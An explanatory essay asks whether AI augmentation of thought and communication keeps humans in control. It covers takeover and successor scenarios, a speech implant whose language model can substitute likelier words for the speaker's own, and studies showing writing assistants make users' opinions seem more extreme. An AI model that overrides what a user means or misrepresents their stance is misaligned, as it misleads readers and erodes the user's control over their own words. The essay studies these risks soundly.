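# Whether augmenting human thought and communication with AI is safe, and how it differs from replacing people

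## What augmentation and replacement mean

Augmentation means increasing what a person can do, using a machine or some other technique, while that person still sets the aims and judges the result. Written notes and slide rules are simple examples. Since the 1950s, scientists and engineers have proposed far stronger forms: computers that take part in a person's thinking, brain-computer interfaces (devices that turn brain activity into commands or text, and in some cases stimulate the brain), drugs for concentration, and the selection of embryos by predicted intelligence. Augmentation that changes the body or brain itself is usually called enhancement.

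Part of the interest in augmentation comes from worry about artificial intelligence. If machines grow more capable every year, people might need to grow more capable too in order to stay in charge. The worry is that people will otherwise be replaced, meaning that a machine or a new kind of being will do what they did. People disagree about whether augmentation makes replacement less likely, partly because of the words themselves, since the same software can augment one person and replace another.

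### A letter to the landlord

Suppose a tenant dictates a letter asking her landlord to repair a boiler, and software turns her speech into text. This is augmentation, because the aim and the words are hers and she reads the letter before sending it. It is still augmentation if another program flags spelling mistakes or suggests firmer wording, as long as she reviews each change and can reject it.

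Now suppose she types one line asking a language model (an AI trained to predict text, which people use to write and answer questions) to get the boiler fixed. The program writes the letter, sends it, and answers the landlord's reply while she is at work. She has delegated the task, meaning that a machine carries it out with little or no human judgement along the way. She chose the aim but not how to pursue it, for instance whether to threaten to withhold the rent.

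In a less clear case between the two, the model writes the whole letter and the tenant sees it before it is sent. If she reads it carefully and strikes out any false claims, she is still the judge of the result. If she glances at it and presses "send", she has delegated that judgment, though a record of her clicks could look the same either way.

A clerk in a landlord's office used to read tenants' letters and draft the answers, and a program now does this. The program has replaced the clerk at that task, in the ordinary sense of the word. Dictation software augments a tenant who uses it to write a letter, but it also does work that people once paid typists to do. Because the same technology can augment some people and replace others, it makes little sense to ask which it does without specifying who is affected.

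Replacement can also mean that machines, rather than people, decide what happens in the world, beyond doing tasks such as typing letters. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In the tenant's case, machines would decide which buildings get heat, who may live in them and what the tenancy laws are, and no person could overrule them. An independent agent with its own aims that takes over from humans in this way is a successor.

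Either kind of replacement can happen without the other. A country could automate nearly all its clerical work and keep its voters, courts and owners in charge. Machines could also take over the few posts that command armies and allocate money while most people kept their jobs. A program that bargains with a landlord on its own for a week is still far from a successor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program an "agentic tool" because it pursues goals someone specified, with some autonomy in how it operates, while its objectives, constraints and conditions of use still depend on human design. The distinction relies on that dependence. If nobody can change the objectives any longer, calling the system a tool does not show that people control it.

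### Where the idea came from

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that society had problems beyond any human mind, and that looking for a genius to solve them was hopeless because intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared this search to breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans might have done to get more physical power. He wanted instead to amplify thought as Watt's engine had eventually amplified physical power, by letting a small effort at the controls direct a large supply of power from elsewhere.

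He could propose this because he took intelligence to be mostly selection. Any random source, given time, will produce every possible answer, and the hard part is picking the right one. A person can amplify selection in two stages, much as a stoker amplifies power. The stoker's small effort gets coal into the furnace, and the burning coal drives the factory. Similarly, a small choice can start a process that does most of the choosing. Ashby imagined hesitating between the only two plumbers he knew. Choosing one is a selection of one bit, a single halving of the possibilities. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his textbook of the same year, gives an example with a machine in the secretary's place. A water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day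 for a year, which takes 36,500 bits of selection. If designing a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat does about 36 times as much selection over the year as its designer did.

Ashby meant the method for larger problems than water baths. A designer could specify a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and no family on less than £500 a year, and leave a machine to find the organisation that meets those conditions. Once the designer has built the machine and connected it to the world, the rest happens, "so far as he is concerned, automatically". By the definitions above this is delegation, or close to it, because the person chooses the criteria and the machine does everything after that. A society could meet all three conditions and still be hateful in some way that nobody thought to write down. In the textbook, Ashby jokingly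 compared an amplifier to a boy who moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them. The boy can do this only while his father cooperates.

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that a computer should do this routine work in close, continuous exchange with a person, who would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. In those systems, he observed, the remaining operators do whatever the machine cannot yet manage,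 and are there more to help it than to be helped by it.

Licklider, who wrote one of the founding papers on augmentation, expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would do little military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider took this to leave roughly five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His paper does not say what people would do afterwards.

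Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such limit. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined the project as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it to suit their needs and find solutions. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect places the building on the hillside, tries out walls and windows, and asks for checks. The clerk computes that one window will dazzle drivers on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart saw the computer as one part of a larger system, made up of a trained person and the artefacts, language and methods that extend their native abilities, and he wanted to improve the whole system. He advised going for the quickest gains first and using the added ability to pursue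 the next ones, so that improvement would compound.

Engelbart worked near a laboratory with the opposite purpose. Markoff (2024) recounts in *Two computer scientists, two visions* how John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set out on the other side of Stanford to build a machine with all of a human's abilities, also with Pentagon money. Markoff complicates the contrast between the two men by pointing out that if each person can do much more, fewer people are needed. Augmenting the workers who keep their jobs can therefore mean replacing the others, in the ordinary sense of the word.

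Compounding gains can also leave people out. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage where he calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Such a machine is now called a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

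*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats augmented humans and AI as routes to the same event. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he compared the resulting change, the "singularity", to the rise of human life on Earth. It might come through AI, through links between computers and users so close that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent, or through biological improvements to the natural intellect. Vinge thought human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable, and he did not offer augmentation as a way to avoid it. He wrote that people could still choose the initial conditions, as someone starting an avalanche can, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. On this view, someone who prefers amplified humans to AI is choosing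 who becomes superhumanly intelligent first.

### Replacement, enhancement and displacement

These writers judged machines mainly by what people could accomplish with them, while the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest looks at how machines affect the people. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) counts as AI any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some part of human mental labour, so even an abacus can qualify. It sorts these relationships into three kinds, which may overlap. In replacement, which Guest calls neutral, the artefact takes over the labour and leaves the person's abilities as they were. In enhancement, which Guest considers beneficial, the person gains a skill. (The term does not refer here to changing the body or brain.) In displacement, which Guest considers harmful, the person is deskilled, losing an ability or never gaining it because a machine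 exercises it instead. Displacement also tends to hide the work of other people the machine depends on.

An abacus enhances, because it does nothing without a person who knows how to move the beads, and practice with it improves mental arithmetic. A calculator displaces when the user is a child who has not yet learned to add. For an adult who can already add, Guest first describes the calculator as a likely enhancement but lists it as a replacement in the accompanying table. This inconsistency is understandable, since the adult gains speed but no skill, and it shows that applying the categories takes judgement.

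Guest treats the alarm clock as a neutral replacement for the "knocker-upper", a person whom workers paid to wake them, but the electronic computer as harmful displacement of the women who did calculations by hand. Both machines ended a trade, so the difference must lie in the skill and standing of the work, or in the erasure of the women from the record, which Guest stresses. Readers could weigh those differently. Guest also classes every use of a language model to write essays as displacement, because the user supplies only a prompt, cannot tell whether the output is right, and forgets the poorly paid workers who refine such systems. This describes the tenant who types one line and presses "send", but it fits poorly with a tenant who has written a hundred such letters and asks the model to tighten one paragraph. Guest judges the calculator by who is using it, which suggests that the two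 tenants' uses should be judged differently too.

### From augmentation to control

Technology companies often join augmentation and control in one sentence. Researchers at IBM, whom Guest quotes, describe human-centred AI as building systems that augment rather than displace human abilities, and they add that it seeks to preserve human control. But making people more able and keeping them in control are two things, and getting from one to the other takes an argument. Spelled out, it has three premises:

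1. The most capable agents steer what happens in the world.
2. Augmentation raises the capability of agents who already have human values.
3. Inside the augmented whole of person and machine, the human remains the one who decides.

If all three hold, augmentation keeps control of the future with beings who want roughly what people want. It is attractive because it starts with a person, who already has human aims, whereas anyone who builds a capable machine from scratch must solve the problem of alignment, which is making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend.

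The claim that the most capable agents steer events is only partly true. Law, ownership, force and weight of numbers all let less capable people direct more capable ones, as when a landlord evicts a smarter tenant, and competition can produce results that no participant chose. If these factors decide who has control, people might keep it without any augmentation, or lose it despite a great deal. If capability decides, the premise can be turned against humans, because augmentation makes people more capable than they were but not necessarily more capable than machines. Good's intelligence explosion and Licklider's concession both describe a time when the machine does better alone. The argument therefore needs a further claim, either that a person with a machine stays ahead of a machine alone or that the lead lasts long enough for people to do something useful with it. Engelbart's compounding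 gains give some reason to hope so, but the gains of Good's machines also compound, without a human to slow them down.

The premise about values fails if the means of augmentation change what the person wants. A drug or an implant might do this directly. Engelbart also listed language among the means, by which he meant the concepts a mind uses to divide up its world. A tool that supplies the terms in which the tenant sees her quarrel with the landlord can change her aims without her noticing. Even if the premise is true, it offers little reassurance, because tyrants and swindlers also have human values in the sense at issue, and augmentation would make them more capable too. Augmentation may also widen the gap between people, leaving the augmented in control of everyone else.

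The premise that the human goes on deciding is the one most open to erosion, because it can become false without anything dramatic happening. The tenant checks the first ten letters, finds them good, and stops checking. An office that reviews each answer loses business to one that does not. The people who remain become the helpers Licklider described, filling gaps in a system that runs on its own. Licklider also expected the contributions of person and machine to blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate, which would make it difficult even to find out whether the human was still deciding. Markoff makes a related objection to plans for joining brains to computers so that humans can control AI. He argues that it would be naive to assume that such a tight coupling could not also let AI control humans. His objection rests on the principle that a channel that carries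 commands to a computer can also carry influence back, and he gives no evidence from actual devices.

### Safe for whom

"Safe" has at least three meanings in these debates. A technology is safe for the user if it does not injure her, mislead her, expose her private information or gradually weaken her abilities. It is safe for other people if her use of it does not harm them. It is safe for long-term human control if people in general, not just the user, keep deciding what happens in the world and can correct their mistakes.

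Good evidence about one kind of safety is weak evidence about the others. A letter-writing program might be safe for a tenant but harm her landlord if it invents a history of complaints and she doesn't notice. If millions of people used it, it might harm no individual and still leave tenants, landlords and housing courts passing along text that nobody has carefully considered. A brain implant can cause an infection without affecting who governs. Clinical trials measure harm to the patient, but no trial of ordinary length could measure effects on human control that develop over decades.

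### Four questions for any case

Four questions bring all this down to a particular technology.

1. Who sets the aims?
2. Can the person check what the technology does, and refuse it?
3. What can the person still do without it?
4. Is the result the same person, or a new agent?

The tenant who dictates does well on all of them. She wants the boiler mended, she reads the text, she could write it by hand, and she remains the same person. If she delegates the task, she still sets the aim, but she checks nothing until the landlord calls. She can also lose control of the aim gradually, as when a program suggests asking for a rent reduction too and she lets it add the request.

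A right to refuse a tool's output is of little use to someone who cannot manage without the tool, so the ability to check its work and the ability to do without it belong together. If the tenant has never learned to write a formal letter, she can reject the machine's draft only by sending nothing. Markoff therefore recommends removable interfaces, so that people can choose when and how they use an AI tool and can function when it is off. The test needs some care with disabled users. A person who cannot speak without a device did not lose his speech by relying on it, so his dependence differs from that of someone who has let an ability lapse.

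Identity is hardly an issue when AI helps someone write a letter. It begins to matter when a technology alters the brain. It becomes a pressing question with embryo selection, which affects who is born, and with computer copies of a brain, because philosophers disagree about whether the original person survives. If the person does not survive, the copy may be a successor, even if its values are human, and the argument that augmentation keeps people in control no longer applies to it.

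## A brain implant that lets a paralysed man speak

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and can leave people unable to move or speak while their thinking stays intact. A speech implant is a brain-computer interface that turns such a person's attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. It looks like the least controversial kind of augmentation because it restores an ability the person had lost. But its software includes a language model, which helps choose each word according to how likely people are to say it, so part of what the listener hears comes from a statistical estimate rather than from the speaker.

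### Two years of use at home

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest trial so far of such a device in daily life. Its one participant, called T15, was 45 when he joined in 2023. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but only people practised at understanding him could follow his speech. He communicated 6.8 words a minute through such an interpreter and typed 6.3 with a mouse he steered with his head. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Cables run from sockets fixed to his skull to a cart of computers.

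For the first nine months, a researcher had to be present whenever he used the system. Then a change in the trial's terms let his carers connect it, which takes about 20 minutes. His use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By the end of the study he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He also moved a computer cursor with signals from the same electrodes. He kept a full-time job, and he told Card and colleagues that he used the system to message friends, manage his finances and instruct his assistant.

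When the researchers showed T15 sentences to copy, the system got 99.2 per cent of the words right, choosing from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. In ordinary conversation only T15 knew what he meant to say, so he rated each sentence himself. He judged 53.3 per cent of them correct at once and corrected another 12.9 per cent. A further 26.1 per cent were "mostly correct", and the rest, nearly 8 per cent, were wrong. He would not rate a sentence correct if it had even "cat" in place of "cats". But he rated a sentence "mostly correct" if about two thirds or more of its words were right, so sentences with that rating could contain serious errors, and one of them read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

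Part of the gap between 99.2 and 53.3 per cent arises because the first figure counts correct words and the second counts perfect sentences. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors fell on words independently, 99.2 per cent accuracy per word would make about 92 per cent of such sentences perfect. Accuracy per word would have to drop to about 94 per cent for only 53.3 per cent of sentences to be perfect. This estimate is rough, since errors cluster and sentences vary in length, but it suggests that conversation is harder for the system than copying.

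T15 also spoke differently in the two settings. In the copying tests that scored above 99 per cent, he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and tired him less. When he mouthed words in copying tests, accuracy was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute. The two results most likely to be quoted, 99.2 per cent accuracy and 56 words a minute, therefore come from different kinds of speech.

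### From brain signals to a sentence

When T15 tries to say a word, neurons that once controlled his lips, tongue and larynx still fire. Every 20 milliseconds, the software counts the electrical spikes of neurons near each electrode and measures the power of the signal in the frequencies where spikes occur. A neural network trained on his earlier attempts takes in the resulting 512 numbers, two for each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, it produces a probability for silence and for each of the 39 phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words in American English.

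The phonemes alone seldom determine which word he meant. The software therefore searches for word sequences that fit the sounds and are likely in English, using a simple language model that estimates each word's probability from the few words before it. Provisional words appear on the screen while he is still speaking. When he stops, the system goes through the whole sentence again and a large language model re-ranks the best candidates. With the newest network, this final step takes a little under two seconds, nearly all of it spent on language modelling. About a year after the operation, the team also began giving the large model his recent sentences, so that words suited to the conversation would rank higher.

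T15 then reads the result. He can select words with his gaze to change them, rate the sentence, and have the computer type it or read it aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness. The decoder also trains on sentences he confirms as correct, which helps it follow slow changes in his brain signals. If he confirms a sentence that contains a wrong word, the decoder trains on that mistake.

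### How the language model can overrule the speaker

A researcher from the laboratory, writing in Discover Magazine, described language models as "key to our system". The usual way to combine them with brain signals is Bayes' rule, which tells how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The idea is older than today's large models. Speier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing with Dynamic Classification Improves P300 Speller Accuracy*, joined a brain-controlled speller to a model of three-letter sequences in this way. For a speech implant the rule is:

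P(word | signals, context) ∝ P(signals | word) × P(word | context)

The first term on the right measures how well the brain signals fit a word. The second is the language model's estimate of how likely the word is, given the preceding words. For a choice between two words, the rule amounts to multiplying odds.

Suppose a man whose sister is called Corrie wants to say "I miss Corrie". In American pronunciation, "Corrie" and "coffee" differ by a single phoneme. His neural signals fit "Corrie" four times as well as "coffee". But people write "I miss coffee" far more often, so the language model rates "coffee" as 20 times more likely. Dividing 20 by 4 gives combined odds of 5 to 1 for "coffee", so the system displays that word instead of his sister's name.

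Now suppose he has been talking about Corrie for some minutes. Given that context, the language model favours "coffee" by only 2 to 1, so the same neural evidence as before now makes the name win by 2 to 1. Feeding recent sentences to the model can therefore help the system decode a speaker's unusual words correctly. It can also work against him, because those sentences are the system's own earlier output. If it wrote "coffee" the first time and he didn't correct it, the next "Corrie" may be more likely to be misread.

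Designers can give the language model more or less weight. If they took the square root of its odds, 20 to 1 would shrink to about 4.5 to 1, and "coffee" would win only narrowly. The system would then get more names right, but it would also produce more nonsense when the brain signals were noisy. Each setting makes some errors more likely, and the person who uses the implant may not be the one who chooses the setting.

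On average the language model helps. If the odds in the example are accurate, "coffee" is the right choice five times in six. But the errors it causes fall mostly on names, jokes, private expressions and other things people seldom say, and these may matter most to the speaker. T15's account in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* fits this. He guesses that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word", and he noticed that sentences of three words or fewer come out worse, since they give the decoder little context. His remarks do not prove that the language model was at fault, because rare words may also be harder to detect in the brain signals.

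### How much of the message comes from the model

Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint in which Gorenshtein and colleagues measured how much the model contributes to a simpler device, the P300 speller. The user watches a grid of characters while the software highlights them in turn. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* explains that the system records the brain's electrical response to each highlighted character and uses these responses to work out which one the user wanted.

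Gorenshtein and colleagues took 3,373 selections by 47 people with ALS and decoded them again with 25 language models, from simple tables of letter sequences to a network with 46.7 billion parameters. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6 per cent of the shift in the final probabilities, and the brain signals accounted for the rest. The median was only 2.9 per cent, so the model contributed very little to most selections, and a minority raised the average. In 4.4 per cent of selections, the combined system chose the right character where the brain signals alone would have missed it.

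These figures are evidence that the software doesn't produce most of the message, at least in a speller. But at 4.4 per cent of letters, a 50-letter message would contain about two rescues on average, and if rescues occurred independently, about nine in ten such messages would contain at least one. The count of rescues also leaves out the opposite error, where the model turns a correct neural choice into a wrong one, as in the example of Corrie. The frequency of that error matters more for authorship than the frequency of rescues.

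The language model's share could be higher or lower in a speech implant than in a speller. A speller picks one character from a few dozen and can flash the grid repeatedly until the evidence is strong. T15's decoder has only one attempt at each sound, must choose among more than 125,000 words, and re-ranks whole sentences, so it relies more on the language model. However, electrodes inside the brain record far more detail than electrodes on the scalp, so the neural evidence may also be much stronger. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech implants by researchers mostly at the company Tether Evo, describes a related trade-off. Decoders that target low-level units such as sounds are vulnerable to noise, while those that target words or meanings directly may let the language model dominate the neural evidence. T15's system decodes phonemes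 first, which should reduce the risk of the language model dominating but not remove it.

Researchers could settle this for T15 by decoding his stored recordings again with the language model weakened or removed. But that would not show how he adapts to the system, because a speaker who learns that it keeps getting a certain name wrong may stop using that name, and the error would then not appear in the recordings.

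### Speech that nobody meant to send

The language model affects which words come out. An implant can also produce words when the user did not mean to say anything, because some of the brain areas that control speech are also active when a person listens to it. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested this with five epilepsy patients who had electrode grids on the surface of their brains. The patients said the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti", aloud or silently, and separately watched and heard a woman say them. The researchers trained decoders only on the patients' own speech, then ran them on brain recordings made while the patients listened. Decoders that were highly reliable at detecting the patients' own syllables sometimes detected speech when the patients were only listening. In a conversation, an implant could therefore produce words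 while its user is still listening to the other person.

Schippers and colleagues also found a likely remedy in a classifier trained on both activities, which could tell hearing from speaking with high accuracy. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, used this approach in a working system for two people who could not speak after strokes. One network detected a possible attempt at speech, a second checked that it was not reading or listening, and a third identified the word only after that check. The system ran for 63.2 minutes without a false activation while the participants listened to podcasts, read articles and tried to speak.

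This is encouraging, but an hour is short. If an event doesn't happen during a period of observation, a standard rule of thumb is that it could plausibly happen up to about three times per period. That would allow nearly three false activations an hour, or 27 in T15's average day of use. The system also had only ten words to choose from, and it waited more than three seconds before identifying one. Newer implants may do better. In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the chief scientific officer of Paradromics says that recordings from the first participant in its speech trial let researchers distinguish attempted, imagined and heard speech, though this is the company's account of one patient. Implants can also activate unintentionally at night. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes how researchers counted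 these activations in one user and built a night mode for the implant.

Decoding inner speech, the silent talk that people direct at themselves, raises problems of privacy as well as accuracy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, published in *Cell* in 2025, Kunz and colleagues decoded some of it from implants. Horak, in *Promising BCI tech can translate thoughts to speech for ALS patients*, calls the study a proof of principle. Doctrow, in a summary for the US National Institutes of Health, reports that the approach could let people communicate more easily than devices that require them to attempt speech. But attempting speech also keeps private thoughts apart from public ones, so a user who no longer has to do it needs another way to mark which sentences are for other people.

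Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to communicate through inner speech, they tried a lock that opens only when the user imagines a chosen phrase. The first safeguard depends on attempted and inner speech staying distinguishable in that user's brain activity. The second protects thoughts only while the lock is closed, so a stray thought can still be decoded after the user opens it. Both protect against accidents, but neither would stop someone who controls the software and wants to listen, or who later applies a better decoder to old recordings.

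### Keeping the words his own

The study saved T15's brain signals and sentences by default and used them to train later decoders. He can stop the saving by switching on a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen and lets the system keep decoding. He can also turn off speech detection altogether. He got both controls more than a year after his operation, when he had already been using the system at home without researchers for about six months.

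He guards against wrong words mainly by correcting them. At first he could only choose among the decoder's five top-ranked sentences. Later versions let him replace single words from a list, ask for new suggestions, and insert or delete words. His corrections were mostly small, changing 12.7 per cent of the words in the sentences he corrected, or a little over one word per sentence. He told Card and colleagues that when he tries to repair a sentence he can nearly always fix a word or two, but gets the whole sentence right only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the replacement list consists of words that suit the context, so "Corrie", which the software passed over as improbable, may be missing from the list too. An on-screen keyboard, which the team added 565 days after surgery, lets him write things that the speech decoder cannot easily produce.

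Correcting errors also takes time, which the implant was supposed to save. A speaker at a dinner table will often accept a sentence that is "mostly correct" and rely on his friends to guess the rest, as people do with slips of the tongue. T15 turns off the rating step three or four times a week, either because he is too far from the eye tracker or so that he can talk quickly in an emergency. By his estimate this affects less than 1 per cent of his sentences, but they include those he speaks in emergencies, when a wrong word could do the most harm.

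He also has a partial veto, because the computer reads a sentence aloud or types it only if he chooses. He can therefore keep a bad sentence from reaching a colleague by email. But someone sitting beside him sees the words on the screen as the system produces them, before he has approved anything. A different kind of implant may leave even less time to stop a mistake. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that researchers at the University of California, Davis, have turned brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and that reanalysed recordings were 94 per cent intelligible. Going straight to sound should leave less room for a language model to substitute a likelier word, but the listener hears any mistake at the same moment as the speaker, as with natural speech.

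Card and colleagues do not describe any display of how confident the system is in each word. "Coffee" at 5 to 1 looks the same on the screen as "coffee" at 5,000 to 1. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that decoders estimate their uncertainty and that researchers judge speech implants partly on it. Shading doubtful words would show T15 which words to check and warn his listeners not to rely too much on them. Showing when the brain signals and the language model pointed to different words would be even more useful, because a fluent sentence is most likely to hide what he meant in those cases. Such a display could be distracting, and it would work only if the system estimated its own reliability accurately.

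### T15's case by the four questions

T15 decides when to speak, to whom and about what, and the language model chooses among words that roughly fit the sounds he is trying to make. The model influences what he says, but much more narrowly than an AI assistant that drafts a whole opinion for its user. The researchers also made choices for him, such as which language model to use and how early to add a privacy mode, though they changed the system repeatedly at his request.

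He also remains the same person. The electrodes record his brain activity without stimulating it, and nothing in the system has aims of its own. He has adapted to the device by mouthing his words, and he reported that he now simply moves the cursor, without imagining moving his hand. People make similar adjustments when they learn to type.

His ability to check and refuse is good but uneven. He reads English well and knows what he meant, so he is better placed than most people who review a machine's work. But he lacks time, and the word he wants is sometimes not on the list. Errors can also affect other people, because his assistant and colleagues act on what the screen shows. A misheard instruction about money could harm him or them. The ratings do not measure how often an error changed what somebody did.

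T15 lost his speech to ALS, so the implant did not deskill him, but he now depends on a cart of computers that he cannot use outside his home, on carers who know how to connect it, and on a research team that maintains the software. If the team stopped supporting it, he would still have his head mouse and the people who have learned to understand him, but he would go back to fewer than seven words a minute, about an eighth of his present speed. He called the system "such a massive step forward" but said of full communication, "We are not there yet". The evidence comes from a single participant, and the paper does not report the trial's main outcomes, which concern the safety of the electrodes, so it is weak evidence about the risks of surgery for other patients. Proposals to put implants in healthy people would have to justify those risks without the benefit of restoring lost speech.

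## AI assistants that write people's messages and opinions

T15 knew what he wanted to say before his implant's software predicted the words, so he could recognise a wrong word even when he couldn't easily fix it. A person who asks a language model for a paragraph often has a view, perhaps a vague one, but no sentences yet, so the first full version of her opinion that she reads is the model's. The usual defence is that a writer who reads a draft, changes what she dislikes and approves the rest has made it her own. If so, the assistant augments her, but if her approval is mostly a formality, she has delegated the expression of her opinions to it.

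### What readers see in an approved text

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this defence on a large scale. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on three political propositions each, such as whether the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this draft until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

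Writers changed the draft only 23 per cent of the time, and most changes were small. They preferred the AI text in 63 per cent of the 4,503 cases and their own in about 16 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. Since they had already written a paragraph themselves, choosing the AI version saved them no effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

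A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had played any part. About ten readers judged each one, on 29 points ranging from the writer's political stance to her likely income. The main analysis compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI version as she had edited it, and left out AI versions that she liked less than her own. With AI, the same people seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and much more informative (by 23.4). They also seemed friendlier, more hopeful and less angry. The odds that readers took a writer for a native speaker of English rose about fourfold. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a fourfold rise turns an even chance into four in five.)

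A shift of 4.5 points is too small to notice in a single paragraph, but because it consistently runs towards the extremes, it does not cancel out over many texts as random misreadings tend to. Someone who read a political forum full of such paragraphs would think people were more divided, surer of themselves and in a better mood than they are.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI made the readers' impressions less accurate. The changes in those impressions therefore don't seem to come from AI correcting for bad writing, which can make people seem less certain or less informed than they are. Writers who felt that a draft expressed their opinion better may have been right about the reasons it gave but missed how confident it made them sound.

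The distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more of the text. Across 20 of the rating scales, it averaged 10.5 points when the model was given only a number and 10.2 when it was given a list of reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the model was given a full paragraph to "improve", and to 4.8 when it was given one to "rewrite". So the model noticeably changed how people came across even when they had written the full paragraph themselves.

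The participants were completing a paid online task, so they had less reason to fix a draft than a councillor writing to her constituents would. The low editing rate is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary life than the preference for AI text, since choosing the better of two finished paragraphs takes little effort. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may distort in other ways.

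In June 2026 the same team tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them pass any part of it to the author. The readers believed that the money they passed on would triple and that the author could send some back. On average, they gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In a further test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones did. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed the impression a writer made. Where it had changed little, readers gave AI-assisted authors only 0.58 pence more, and the extra persuasion disappeared.

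Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion itself produces the trust and persuasion. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because AI changed the impression most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph would compare badly with almost any competent alternative.

### Warnings and remedies

Writers objected to some of these changes when the researchers described them. They had approved drafts that made their writing clearer and their politics seem more extreme, but when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to do each, they rated the first 80.8 out of 100 on average and the second 35.

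Perhaps the earlier writers didn't know how AI can affect their writing. Röttger and colleagues gave 669 new writers the same task and made most of them dismiss a pop-up notice first. Some notices warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, some said that it makes writing clearer, and some mentioned both kinds of effect. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the draft or which version they preferred.

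Each notice went to fewer than 200 writers, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The notices also described a general tendency of AI and did not point to the sentence in the draft that overstated the writer's view, so a writer could believe the warning and still see nothing wrong with her paragraph. A more specific aid might work better. Welzel and Vincent (2026, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*) built an editor that shows writers how closely their text matches an AI suggestion, and it seemed to make users more aware of what they had borrowed. But only four people tried it, and a writer who knows she has borrowed a phrase may be happy to keep it.

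Instructing the model did not clearly help either. Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to its instructions, explaining the polarising effect and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. The effect went from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop small enough to be chance. (The starting figure is higher than 4.5 because the models in this test worked only from lists of reasons, which left them more to fill in.)

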